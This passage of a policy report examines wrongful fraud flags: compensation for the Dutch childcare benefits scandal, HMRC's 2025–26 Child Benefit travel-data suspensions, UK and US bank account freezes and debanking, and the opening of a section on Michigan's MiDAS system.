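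A second parliamentary inquiry looked at fraud policy more broadly. Its 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, again found failings in parliament, government and the courts. Neither inquiry treated the scandal as mainly a software failure.

### Compensation

The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. This standard minimum let parents get some money without first proving each loss, which helped people whom the tax office had already overwhelmed with demands for evidence.

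Applicants first had a quick test and then a fuller assessment that included their own account of what had happened. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report, gives the results up to the end of 2025:

| Result | Number or amount |
|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 |
| Applications assessed or closed | 69,218 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
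| Average award after assessment | €40,418 |
| Awards of €30,000 or less | 26,532 |
| Awards above €90,000 | 1,864 |

About 9,000 of the closed applications came from people who had declined the fuller assessment, including 3,337 who were content with the €30,000. When the calculated compensation is higher than the minimum, it includes €500 for distress for every six months the problems lasted, so ten years adds €10,000.

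According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), another set of ministerial answers, the compensation scheme's quick test missed 14,805 parents who were later recognised as victims in the fuller assessment. They make up about a third of all recognised victims.

Errors in the other direction may be even more common. Insiders believe that at least 20,000 people, nearly half of everyone the government recognised, received compensation wrongly. At €30,000 or more each, those payments would total at least €600 million. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims.

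The ministry did not explicitly deny the estimate but said that no one could draw a firm conclusion without reassessing every file. It has no plans to reassess them or to ask for the money back. Reopening the files would put thousands of parents through another investigation by the institution that wronged many of them.

By the end of 2025 the government had spent about €6.9 billion on the operation, of which only about €1.7 billion was compensation from the assessments. The operation also covers debt relief, help from local councils, and payments to children and former partners. Its total budget is now about €11.3 billion, more than a thousand times the estimated cost of the Bulgarian fraud. This is not a full cost-benefit comparison, because the crackdown targeted other fraud too, but enforcement would have had to prevent an enormous amount of fraud to justify that cost.

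Some of the money has helped. The government says it has dealt with 99% of the parents with public debts, and that 99% of those who reported private debts have received a decision.

### Delays in 2026

Parents who disagree with a decision can wait a long time. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. The legal limit for a decision is usually 12 weeks when an advisory committee is involved, plus a possible six-week extension, but the committee alone was taking 21 weeks on average. Courts had ordered the compensation agency to decide by a set date in 17,937 cases, and it had missed that date in 14,083 of them (79%).

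In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that the benefits service had become bogged down. At least two lower courts still continued to impose penalty payments for late decisions, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026).

The largest remaining task is compensating parents whose losses exceed their first award. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that can handle roughly 900 cases a year, so the last might have waited a decade. The government now steers parents towards two faster routes that offer standard amounts. In both, it assumes that the tax office's demands caused the problems a family had at the time. Parents who reject the standard offer can ask for an individual calculation, but they have to show a plausible link between the demand and each loss, and the ministry expects many of them to get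 less.

The two faster routes are a foundation, SGH, which listens to parents' stories and then proposes a sum, and a government website, MijnHerstel. Four out of five parents choose SGH, although the website can make an offer in about a month and SGH takes three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that in September SGH was completing about 300 cases a month but needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. The state secretary, Sandra Palmen, set up a taskforce to speed up the work. Moinat's parliamentary questions that month, *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), cited a wait of 180 days before SGH began work on a claim.

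Children's claims are also unresolved. Some affected families had children taken into care, and the government had promised to re-examine all of those files. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government will not do so for now, so families still have no official answer on whether the debts contributed to the removals.

On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children. The ruling concerns a single family, but it could encourage others to sue. Eight days later, three MPs raised the ruling with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

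## Suspending first and asking later: the British Child Benefit checks

As in the Dutch system, families subject to HMRC's Child Benefit checks lost money before anyone had decided whether they were entitled to it. The sums were far smaller, and HMRC began correcting the harm within weeks of noticing it. HMRC had also run a pilot the year before, so auditors could compare the results before and after it changed the process.

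### What the travel data can show

HMRC gives the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office checks these against its travel records and tells HMRC which claimants seem to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office, the records come mainly from passenger details that airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel operators must send before each journey, so cancelled trips appear in them. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and its data on arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. HMRC therefore had to infer both the departure and the return from passenger lists.

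Returns were especially easy to miss because, until the 2026 redesign, the match covered only flights. A family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed to have left for good. A family in Northern Ireland might fly out of Belfast on holiday, fly back to Dublin and drive home across the border, and the Home Office would have no record of their return.

HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) were entitled to the benefit, according to a September 2026 letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks. But those 744 were only about 5% of all the people whose payments it wrongly suspended, so the Irish border explains little of the overall error rate.

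The pilot had not revealed the problem. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested that the pilot had included too few people from Northern Ireland, probably about 140. But if close to nine in ten of those flags had been wrong, 140 cases would have been enough to show it, provided someone had examined them separately. The pilot's employment check may have hidden the problem by removing many of these people early on.

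### The 2024 pilot

HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It removed 79 of these for reasons such as a claimant's death or a government posting abroad. In the employment check, experienced staff searched payroll tax records and removed another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 2,245 of those claimants (61%) ineligible.

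Few claimants emigrate, so 46% of the matches were wrong before the employment check, even though less than 1% of the sample was wrongly matched.

Early reports of the pilot were more favourable. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* puts the number of people removed from the benefit at 2,600. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants successfully appealed about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility, which would account for the difference.

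In the pilot, too, HMRC suspended payments at the start of every enquiry, and it took the 61% precision as support for doing so. But it had also stopped payments to 1,411 families who were entitled to them. By the threshold formula, suspending everyone at that precision makes sense only if a wrongful suspension is no more than about one and a half times as bad as paying an emigrant until the enquiry ends.

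Suspending payments was also a way to get claimants to respond. HMRC wrote in an internal document, quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us". There was some logic in this, because few claimants had attended the telephone interviews that HMRC offered early in the pilot, and someone who has emigrated has good reason to ignore a letter.

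But waiting would have cost little compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved. Child Benefit in 2026–27 is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. At those rates, another four weeks of payments to all 9,300 claimants whom HMRC later found ineligible would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.7 million if each had two.

### What changed in the rollout

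HMRC had planned to use experienced compliance staff from tax credits, an older benefit that was closing. They were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The employment check takes some judgement, because a company director or someone with a workplace pension can appear on a British payroll while living abroad. HMRC thought the check too complicated for inexperienced staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after families had already lost their payments.

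After the problems emerged, HMRC trained the new staff to do a simplified check. By mid-November they had used it to restore 5,327 payments. HMRC could presumably have simplified the check in August and spared those families the suspension.

The Home Office data also changed, from covering absences in the previous 12 months in the pilot to covering five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned this and did not notice until the rollout was under way, because the share of claimants with a match had stayed about the same. An absence that ended four years ago is poor evidence of where someone lives now. Some of the flagged claims were for children born after the supposed absence.

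The 14-page letter replaced a six-page one and went to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which HMRC believes was most of those it wrote to. HMRC lengthened the letter because the pilot had shown that it needed more information to identify people who had moved to Europe but could still claim under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. But it sent the longer form to everyone who had been to one of these countries, including British families on holiday. The form asked for travel tickets showing the dates of departure and return, which a family that had never boarded would struggle to supply.

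HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and early September, about 2,000 in total. It began to scale up in mid-September without knowing how many of those first 2,000 flags were wrong, because it did not start deciding cases until October. Calls from claimants nearly tripled in the week of 29 September. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament, HMRC discovered the problem in mid-October. It opened almost 10,000 more enquiries in the fortnight from 13 October and stopped only at the end of the month.

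### How many of the flags were right

The National Audit Office compared the two stages by counting all the matches that HMRC investigated, including those it dropped after an employment check:

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
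| Removed by employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Together, the people confirmed eligible and those removed by the employment check made up 46% of matches in the pilot and 59% in the rollout. The 527 people in the pilot never lost a payment, but the 5,327 in the rollout did.

Moving the check explains why so many more families were suspended, but only partly explains the lower success rate. If HMRC had removed those 5,327 people before opening any enquiries, it would have found about 49% of the rest ineligible, compared with 61% in the pilot. The five-year search may account for part of this gap. HMRC attributes the gap to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without sending documents, from late October, which probably cleared some who had emigrated. But HMRC also treated people who never replied as ineligible, and some of them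 may have been entitled.

Even in the pilot, the employment check cleared only about a quarter of the matched people who were entitled to the benefit. It can't clear parents who are self-employed or have no job. Keeping the check would have spared thousands of families, but thousands more would still have lost their payments because the rule was to suspend first and ask later.

By the end of December, HMRC had resolved 93% of the claims it eventually confirmed as eligible, leaving about 1,000 entitled families waiting into the new year. By April it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, fewer than one in 250 of those whose payments it had wrongly suspended.

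### Why the published figures differ

HMRC, the auditors and the press have published very different numbers of wrongly suspended claimants:

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,673 (15%) | End of October 2025 | People cleared so far, with most cases still open |
| 17,048 (71%) | End of December 2025 | People reported as cleared, including some whom HMRC had never suspended |
| 14,156 (59%) | April 2026 | Everyone suspended and then cleared, including by the employment check |
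| Over 8,000 | April 2026 | Apparently only the 8,829 cleared without the employment check |
| About 14,400 (61%) | July 2026 | Everyone suspended and then cleared, after further reviews |

Marks gave the Treasury Committee the figure of 17,048 in January, which led to headlines about 17,000 reinstated families. HMRC corrected the figure in March. Beyond the Vote's summary of the correction, *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), explains that staff had counted cases they assessed but never opened. The revised total for the end of December is 12,800.

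The National Audit Office said in its press release that "over 8000" claimants had their payments suspended without warning. This number is too low, since the 5,327 people whom the employment check cleared had also lost their payments without warning. The best count of wrongful suspensions is therefore the latest one, about 14,400.

Interim results would have been misleading even without the counting error. At the end of November, HMRC had found only 8% of the people in closed cases ineligible, but by the end of February the figure was 41%. Families who need the money tend to answer quickly, and the employment check had also cleared thousands of people by then. HMRC has to wait for the deadline to pass before it can decide the cases of people who don't answer. Marks allowed for this in January, when only 5% of the cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, and told MPs that the final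 figure would probably be between 30% and 50%. By July it was 39%.

### Who approved the changes

At a workshop in May 2025, staff decided to move the employment check and lengthen the letter. They told auditors they had felt empowered to do so. HMRC had not put any one senior official in charge of the project, and no committee was responsible for approving the move from pilot to full operation. The team's targets and measures concerned ineligible claims found and losses prevented. The team did not ask HMRC's customer experience specialists to look at the letters. In its equality assessment, the team predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for entitled families.

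A cross-government board had to approve the data sharing. In July it gave final approval for the expansion, based on the good results of a pilot that had included an upfront employment check. HMRC had already decided to drop that check but did not tell the board, because it considered the change an internal matter. The board's remit does not cover how a department runs its enquiries, although the board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes.

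In November the Treasury Committee called HMRC's approach "cavalier", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. HMRC apologised and commissioned an internal audit, which had found most of these failings by December.

### The restart in March 2026

HMRC now asks claimants before it suspends their payments and gives them a month to reply. If they don't, it stops the payments and gives them another month to send evidence. It has restored the employment check at the start and added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the data match. It also excludes people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and claims for children born after the absence. It has cut the first form to six pages and asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

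Advice groups had suggested asking people whether they had travelled, and the new form lets them declare that they did not travel as planned. According to The Detail, one group also warned that a month is short when HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. That problem remains, and a family that never sees the letter will still lose its payments.

At first HMRC opened only 50 new cases a week, while a separate team checked the handling of every one and staff rang claimants to ask whether they had understood the letters. HMRC raised the cap to 100 a week in the second half of April. A cap like this limits how many people a mistake can affect before anyone notices it, and HMRC had no comparable cap in the autumn of 2025.

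Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said that HMRC "should not be discouraged from pursuing innovative ways to reduce fraud and error". Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* reports that Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, also commended the pilot. The results support them, since the match found thousands of ineligible claimants whom HMRC's older methods would probably have missed. The Department for Work and Pensions is considering using the same travel data for its own benefits.

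By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process, so by then it must have been opening well over 100 a week. It had closed about 650 of them and found almost half of those claimants ineligible. The final share may be higher, because people who don't reply take longer to process. But the share so far is close to the 49% that the first rollout would have achieved with the employment check at the start, so there is little sign yet that the other changes have made the flags much more accurate. Roughly half the families flagged are still entitled to their benefit, but most of them should now get a letter to answer while their payments continue.

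Marks now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government forecast in 2024. To make up some of the shortfall, HMRC proposes to search a longer period of travel records again, this time deliberately, with a safeguard to exclude absences from before the family's claim.

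## Frozen and closed bank accounts

HMRC at least told families by letter what it suspected, but a bank that freezes an account may break the law if it tells the customer what it suspects. Although banks watch for crime on the state's behalf, they are private companies, and in Britain they can mostly choose their customers.

### From an alert to a closure

Transaction monitoring software checks payments for patterns associated with crime. Suppose a cleaner who usually receives £1,500 a month in wages sells her car for £6,000 to pay for her mother's operation. The money arrives in her account on Friday, and on Saturday she tries to send £5,500 abroad. The software raises an alert, because criminals often move stolen money through other people's accounts in this way.

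In a first review called triage, an analyst at the bank looks at the alert, her past payments and what she told the bank when she opened the account. The analyst can dismiss the alert or ask her where the money came from. If the suspicion remains, the analyst reports it internally to the bank's nominated officer, who decides whether to send a suspicious activity report to the government. British banks send these reports to the National Crime Agency (NCA), and American banks send them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

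Filing a report does not itself stop a payment, but a bank that suspects the £5,500 is criminal money could commit an offence by sending it. To protect itself, the bank can ask the NCA for consent, known as a defence against money laundering. *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), a review by the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British banks, sets out the timetable. The NCA has seven days to decide, and the bank must hold the payment in the meantime. If the NCA refuses, the police have 31 days to act, and a court can extend that period to 186 days. The cleaner could be without her money for a week or more than six months.

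Banks can also freeze an account without asking the NCA. Their contracts may let them block a card or online banking when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Money laundering rules require them to stop transactions if they can't complete their checks on a customer. A customer who can't produce the right document may therefore lose access to her money even though nobody suspects her of a crime.

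Closing the account is a separate decision, which the bank can take before the police have concluded anything.

Banks and software vendors often say that more than nine in ten alerts are false. That estimate comes from the industry, and it generally counts alerts that analysts dismissed, not customers who turned out to be innocent. The nearest official figures start one step later, with internal reports. The FCA released these totals for banks and building societies under freedom of information law:

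| | 2019/20 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports of suspicion | 924,014 | 1,684,712 |
| Reports sent to the NCA | 469,190 | 620,872 |
| Requests for consent | 22,715 | 32,821 |
| Customers dropped over financial crime | 256,176 | 473,556 |
| Applicants refused over financial crime | 385,602 | 1,076,895 |
| Full-time equivalent UK staff in financial crime roles | 11,256 | 20,009 |

Internal reports rose by 82% in five years, but reports to the NCA rose by only 32%. Nominated officers passed on about half of the internal reports they received in 2019/20 and about 37% in 2024/25. Some of the reports they didn't pass on may have been duplicates, but the fall suggests that banks are generating many more suspicions that their own officers don't find convincing. As with benefit fraud, a low base rate can make most flags wrongful.

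Banks dropped 85% more customers in 2024/25 than five years earlier. The totals do not show how many of them had done anything wrong. The FCA routinely collects figures only for account closures that banks attribute to financial crime, not for all closures.

### Why the bank may not explain

Staff at a British bank can commit a crime, called tipping off, if they tell a customer that the bank has reported her and the disclosure could harm an investigation. American law also makes suspicious activity reports confidential. This secrecy is justified because warning a customer who really was passing on stolen money would give her time to empty her other accounts and alert whoever had recruited her.

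The same silence also harms innocent customers. The cleaner could clear herself with the receipt for her car, but she may not know that the bank is worried about that payment. Bank staff may risk prosecution if they explain, whereas the Dutch tax office could have told parents which document was missing.

The ban is narrower than the bank's replies might suggest. A bank can still ask about a payment as part of its ordinary checks, and the FCA expects it to communicate where possible and to finish its investigation in a reasonable time. But an employee is safer saying nothing. Silence can also hide a poor decision, since a customer the bank dropped because she was unprofitable may get the same vague letter as one it reported to the police.

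### What the reports achieve

The NCA's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* count 866,616 suspicious activity reports from all sectors in the year to March 2025, of which about 57,700 asked for consent. According to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, such requests were the main reason authorities restrained a record sum that year.

However, the authorities let most payments go ahead. Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22* (2023) reports that the NCA received about 83,000 requests in the latest year and refused just over 2,000, roughly one in 40. It later granted many of those too. A granted request does not prove that the customer was innocent, because the police may lack the time to act or may want to see where the money goes. But if the customer was honest, the bank delayed the payment for nothing.

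Requiring banks to seek consent less often seems to have done little harm. In 2023 the government raised the value below which they can make certain payments without it. Requests fell, but the NCA's *SARs Annual Report 2024* found "no marked impact on the volume of assets denied" to criminals. Refusals increased significantly. The change spared many customers a delay and let the agency concentrate on larger sums.

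Reports also help when nobody asks for consent. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* estimates that suspicious activity reports of all kinds helped deny criminals £230.4 million in the financial year ending in 2023, 36% of the national total.

American banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). One measure of their usefulness is how many criminal investigations they start. Only 11.7% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, opened that year began with a filing from a bank or other business, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank critical of the reporting system, estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 investigations. That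 would mean about 275 investigations began with a suspicious activity report, or one for every 17,000 reports filed.

This makes the system look worse than it is, because investigators also use reports in cases they have already opened. In 88.6% of new IRS cases, the main suspect was the subject of at least one report. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) arrested 5,957 people linked to such reports, and 2,795 were convicted. Even counting these uses, most reports do not help an investigation soon after they are filed. Across five FBI programmes, FinCEN's counts of the year's reports naming people under investigation add up to about 20,000, or 0.4% of all those filed. Other agencies also use the reports, and some reports may become useful years later.

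American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 whether or not they suspect anything. Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) describes a GAO audit that found law enforcement had looked up about 5.4% of these reports in FinCEN's search portal from 2014 to 2023. This figure is often quoted about unread reports, but it does not cover reports of suspicion, which are separate documents.

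The GAO had also found that FinCEN received little information about how investigators used the reports, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). Banks probably learn even less. They can see whether an analyst dismissed an alert but seldom whether the customer was guilty. Software that learns from analysts' decisions will therefore tend to repeat their mistakes, much as Rotterdam's model repeated those of the city's investigators.

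### Dropping a whole class of customers

A bank may close the cleaner's account because of her own payments. It may also drop every customer who runs a money transfer business, whatever their individual record. Dropping or refusing whole categories of customers to avoid legal risk is called de-risking.

The FCA tells banks they should rarely need to do this, because money laundering rules ask them to judge each relationship on its risk. However, the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024), a follow-up based partly on customers' case files, reports that banks often treated pawnbrokers, defence companies and adult entertainment businesses as high-risk or ineligible. Several banks told the FCA they would in theory accept adult entertainment businesses, but it saw examples of the same banks turning them away or closing their accounts.

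Workers in that industry said that after an account closure, those who used a personal account for business revealed their real names to clients, which exposed them to blackmail. Some reported that banks had closed their relatives' accounts as well.

Charities have a different problem, because their structure often doesn't fit a bank's forms well. Several complained that when one of an account's signatories changed, banks wanted all of them to come to a branch together. The banks' concern is also reasonable, since one charity had more than 100 trustees and checking them all takes work. If a bank stops serving such a charity, an aid project can run out of money even though nobody suspects it of financing crime.

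Money transfer firms, which many migrants use to send money home, need bank accounts. British banks must give payment firms access on proportionate and non-discriminatory terms and must tell the FCA why they refuse an account. But the FCA does not read this as an absolute duty to provide one, and banks may refuse because of cost or risk.

Automated screening may also disadvantage people because of their names. Representatives of Muslim communities told the FCA that applicants with a "Muslim-sounding" name seemed more likely to be rejected. The FCA reported this concern without confirming it, and many banks kept records too poor to test it. The FCA now expects banks that screen applications automatically to monitor the results for specific groups.

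### Why closing an account is cheap for a bank

The gap between the cost of missing fraud and the cost of flagging an innocent person is even wider for banks than for welfare agencies. Losing one small customer costs a bank almost nothing. In the 2025 fiscal year, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on TD Bank, a cash-transport company and a casino.

Suppose losing the customer costs the bank £100, and keeping a launderer costs it £10,000 on average, including the small chance of a large fine. By the threshold formula, the bank saves money by closing any account that is more than about 1% likely to involve laundering. Among customers at that threshold, 99 in 100 are innocent. If the bank also had to pay the £2,000 that a wrongful closure might cost the customer, the threshold would rise to about 17%.

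Repeated reports of suspicious activity also give a bank a reason to close an account. A bank that has reported a cleaner three times but kept her account open has a written record of suspecting her. If she later turned out to be a criminal, the bank would have to explain to its regulator why it hadn't closed the account. Closing it avoids that risk, even if all three reports came from her harmless habit of sending money to her mother.

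A bank may drop some customers because checking them costs too much, almost regardless of how likely they are to commit a crime. If a bank earns £100 a year from a small business and has to spend £500 on extra checks, it loses money even if it is certain the business is honest. Better software would save that account only by making the checks cheaper. The FCA accepts that banks may refuse or drop uneconomical customers, except for basic accounts.

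### The banks' case

Fraud is a very large problem for banks. Mortgage Solutions' *Farage-inspired de-banking review reveals zero accounts closed solely due to political beliefs* (2023) cites the FCA's figure of 3.7 million fraud incidents in England and Wales in 2022, or 40% of all crime. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade body, victims lost £485.2 million that year in scams where criminals persuaded them to make a bank transfer.

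Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of these scams, up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank that received the money normally pays half. The rule helps victims and gives banks a good reason to look for scammers' accounts. But it raises the receiving bank's cost of missing a fraud without raising its cost of freezing the wrong account.

Speed matters more for banks than it does for Child Benefit. HMRC risked only a few weeks of small payments by waiting for a reply. If a bank waits a day, a scammer may already have moved a victim's life savings. Fast action can recover stolen money. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to FinCEN's recovery programme. Foreign partners froze half of that, and more than $95 million went back to the victims.

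This is a strong argument for freezing a suspicious payment quickly, and for requiring little evidence when the freeze lasts only hours. It is a much weaker argument for a freeze that lasts weeks without anyone reviewing the case, or for closing the account. Closing an account recovers nothing for the victim, and a determined criminal can try another bank.

### Life without an account

The FCA estimated that 1.1 million British adults had no payment account in May 2022, though some of them did not want one. People without an account have difficulty receiving wages and often pay more for things because they cannot use the cheapest payment method. A business without one may have to stop trading. Some people may turn to unregulated lenders or money handlers.

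Britain has a partial remedy. The nine largest banks and building societies must offer a free basic account, without an overdraft, to eligible people who cannot get another one. Asylum seekers and former prisoners can qualify. Britain had about 7.4 million of these accounts in June 2023. A bank cannot refuse one on the grounds that the customer might damage its reputation, but it must refuse if opening the account would break money laundering or immigration law.

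Eligible people don't always find out about the accounts. Some providers did not mention them clearly on their websites, and the FCA saw no evidence that banks told customers about them when closing an account over reputational risk. Some providers also did not tell applicants that they could prove their identity without the standard documents, which homeless people and refugees are especially likely to lack. Others assumed that a person with a learning disability needed someone else with legal power to manage the account.

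### How often customers win

A customer who thinks a closure was unfair must first complain to the bank and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes out of court. Its staff can read the confidential material behind a closure without tipping off the customer. They can order the bank to reopen the account or pay compensation.

The ombudsman received almost 3,900 complaints about account closures in the year to April 2024, 44% more than the year before, according to Today in the Markets' *‘Debanking’ complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*. The ombudsman decided 36% of cases in the customer's favour, up from less than 30% in the previous three years. Grampian Online's *Debanking complaints surge 44% as businesses hit by account closures* reports that complaints from businesses rose 81%, to 666.

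If 36% of those complaints succeeded, about 1,400 customers won in a year when banks and building societies dropped about 421,000 customers over financial crime. The two groups don't match exactly, since some complaints are about accounts closed for other reasons. But so few people complain that the ombudsman's decisions can't show how often banks are wrong. A successful complaint also doesn't always mean that the bank misjudged the customer, because the ombudsman can award compensation for closing an account without enough notice.

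The success rate is not unusually high either. The Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 34% of complaints across all financial products in 2024/25 and 30% in 2025/26, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*.

### The dispute over debanking

"Debanking" can refer to any refusal or closure of a bank account, but the public argument has mostly been about accounts closed for political reasons. In 2023 Nigel Farage, a British politician, accused the private bank Coutts of trying to close his account because it disagreed with his beliefs. The government asked the FCA to find out whether this was happening to other people.

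The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked 34 banks and payment firms for data. The firms reported four account closures and four complaints in which a customer's opinions were recorded as the reason. The FCA followed these up and found that opinions were not the main reason in any of them. Most involved bad behaviour, such as racist language towards staff.

In 2024 the FCA looked at individual files, including those of politicians, activists and journalists, and again found no evidence that banks had closed accounts for political reasons. This makes a widespread practice unlikely, but the banks could identify only a small number of relevant cases, and many files were brief or missing. The FCA then asked senior managers to sign a statement that they had not closed accounts over lawful political views. The signed statements are useful for holding managers responsible later, but they are hardly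 independent evidence.

The review did find that banks used "reputational risk" inconsistently and often without a clear explanation, so a person could lose an account for a bad reason unrelated to politics. For example, the FCA could not see why a customer's old conviction for a non-violent offence would damage a bank's reputation.

President Trump signed an executive order on debanking in August 2025. In it, he directed US regulators to investigate whether banks had denied services because of customers' political beliefs or lawful businesses, and to withdraw rules that encouraged such denials, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC releases preliminary findings on alleged debanking by large banks* (2025). Regulators must also refer unlawful religious debanking to the Attorney General.

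The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest. In preliminary findings that December, the OCC (2025) reported that between 2020 and 2023 these banks had restricted services to lawful industries, often out of concern for their public image. The industries included coal, firearms, private prisons, tobacco, adult entertainment and cryptocurrency. One bank restricted activities that were legal but "contrary to [the bank's] values". Some banks also gave extra scrutiny to individuals who had attracted bad press.

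These findings support the claim that banks judged whole categories of customers for reasons other than crime or credit. They are weaker evidence that ordinary people lost accounts because of their politics. Many of the policies restricted loans, such as those for Arctic drilling, and others only required a senior employee's approval. The OCC was still searching nearly 100,000 complaints for cases of political and religious discrimination. Banks attributed many of their cryptocurrency limits to financial crime, which may have been a sound reason.

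In October 2025 the OCC and another regulator proposed to stop their examiners from criticising banks over reputational risk or pressing them to close accounts because of a customer's views. This would remove one source of pressure, but banks could still be fined for missing money laundering. TD Bank, one of the nine banks under review for turning customers away, had been fined a year earlier for failing to control laundering. According to Mondaq's *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation*, banks that follow regulators' rules today risk being punished for it later.

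### Notice and a right to an account

British regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026 require banks to give at least 90 days' notice before closing a payment account, up from two months. According to CMS's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025/688*, banks must also give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision, and mention any right to go to the ombudsman. Banks must give reasons for refusing a basic account as well.

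The rule covers only open-ended contracts that began on or after that date, so someone who has banked with the same company since 2015 doesn't benefit. Bird & Bird's *Sit up and give notice*, a law firm's guide to the draft, explains that banks also need not give reasons where they suspect financial crime. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that the draft required no notice in some cases where a bank must carry out money laundering checks.

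These exceptions would cover many account closures. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) shows that in 2024/25 retail and wholesale banks ended 453,230 customer relationships mainly because of financial crime, ten times as many as in 2016/17. Many of those customers would still get no explanation. The rule should help people whom a bank drops for commercial reasons, provided the bank doesn't describe a general worry about their industry as a suspicion about them.

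Other European countries put more weight on access. EU law gives people who live legally in the Union a right to a basic payment account, and under the European Banking Authority's 2023 guidelines, banks should consider managing a customer's risk, for example by limiting services, before refusing the customer. France adds a quick appeal for residents facing closure, and Belgium extends the right to businesses. A charity or money transfer firm in Britain has no such right, and the FCA has left Parliament to decide whether to create one.

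## What human reviewers catch and miss

When people complain about wrongful flags, agencies often reply that a human makes the final decision, as Sweden's Social Insurance Agency and the British Department for Work and Pensions did. Cases from Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency provide a rough test of that defence. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the agency's software decided about 40,000 fraud cases on its own and sent about 23,000 others to an investigator. The agency later re-examined both groups.

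### How Michigan's software decided fraud cases

The software, Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), ran on fixed rules that the agency had chosen, and those rules had no way to determine what a claimant had intended. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's wage report conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If no answer arrived, the software recorded that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency. Some answers on the form led to the same result even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional.

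The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the sum. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the software started collecting, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, and a year later the agency treated her failure to respond as fraud. It billed her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but by then she had little reason to read them.

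Like Robodebt, MiDAS spread wages evenly, but over a quarter rather than a year. The agency credited one claimant with $733.45 in each of 13 weeks.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that penalties and interest in the agency's special fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The state legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance its budget.

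### How many findings were wrong

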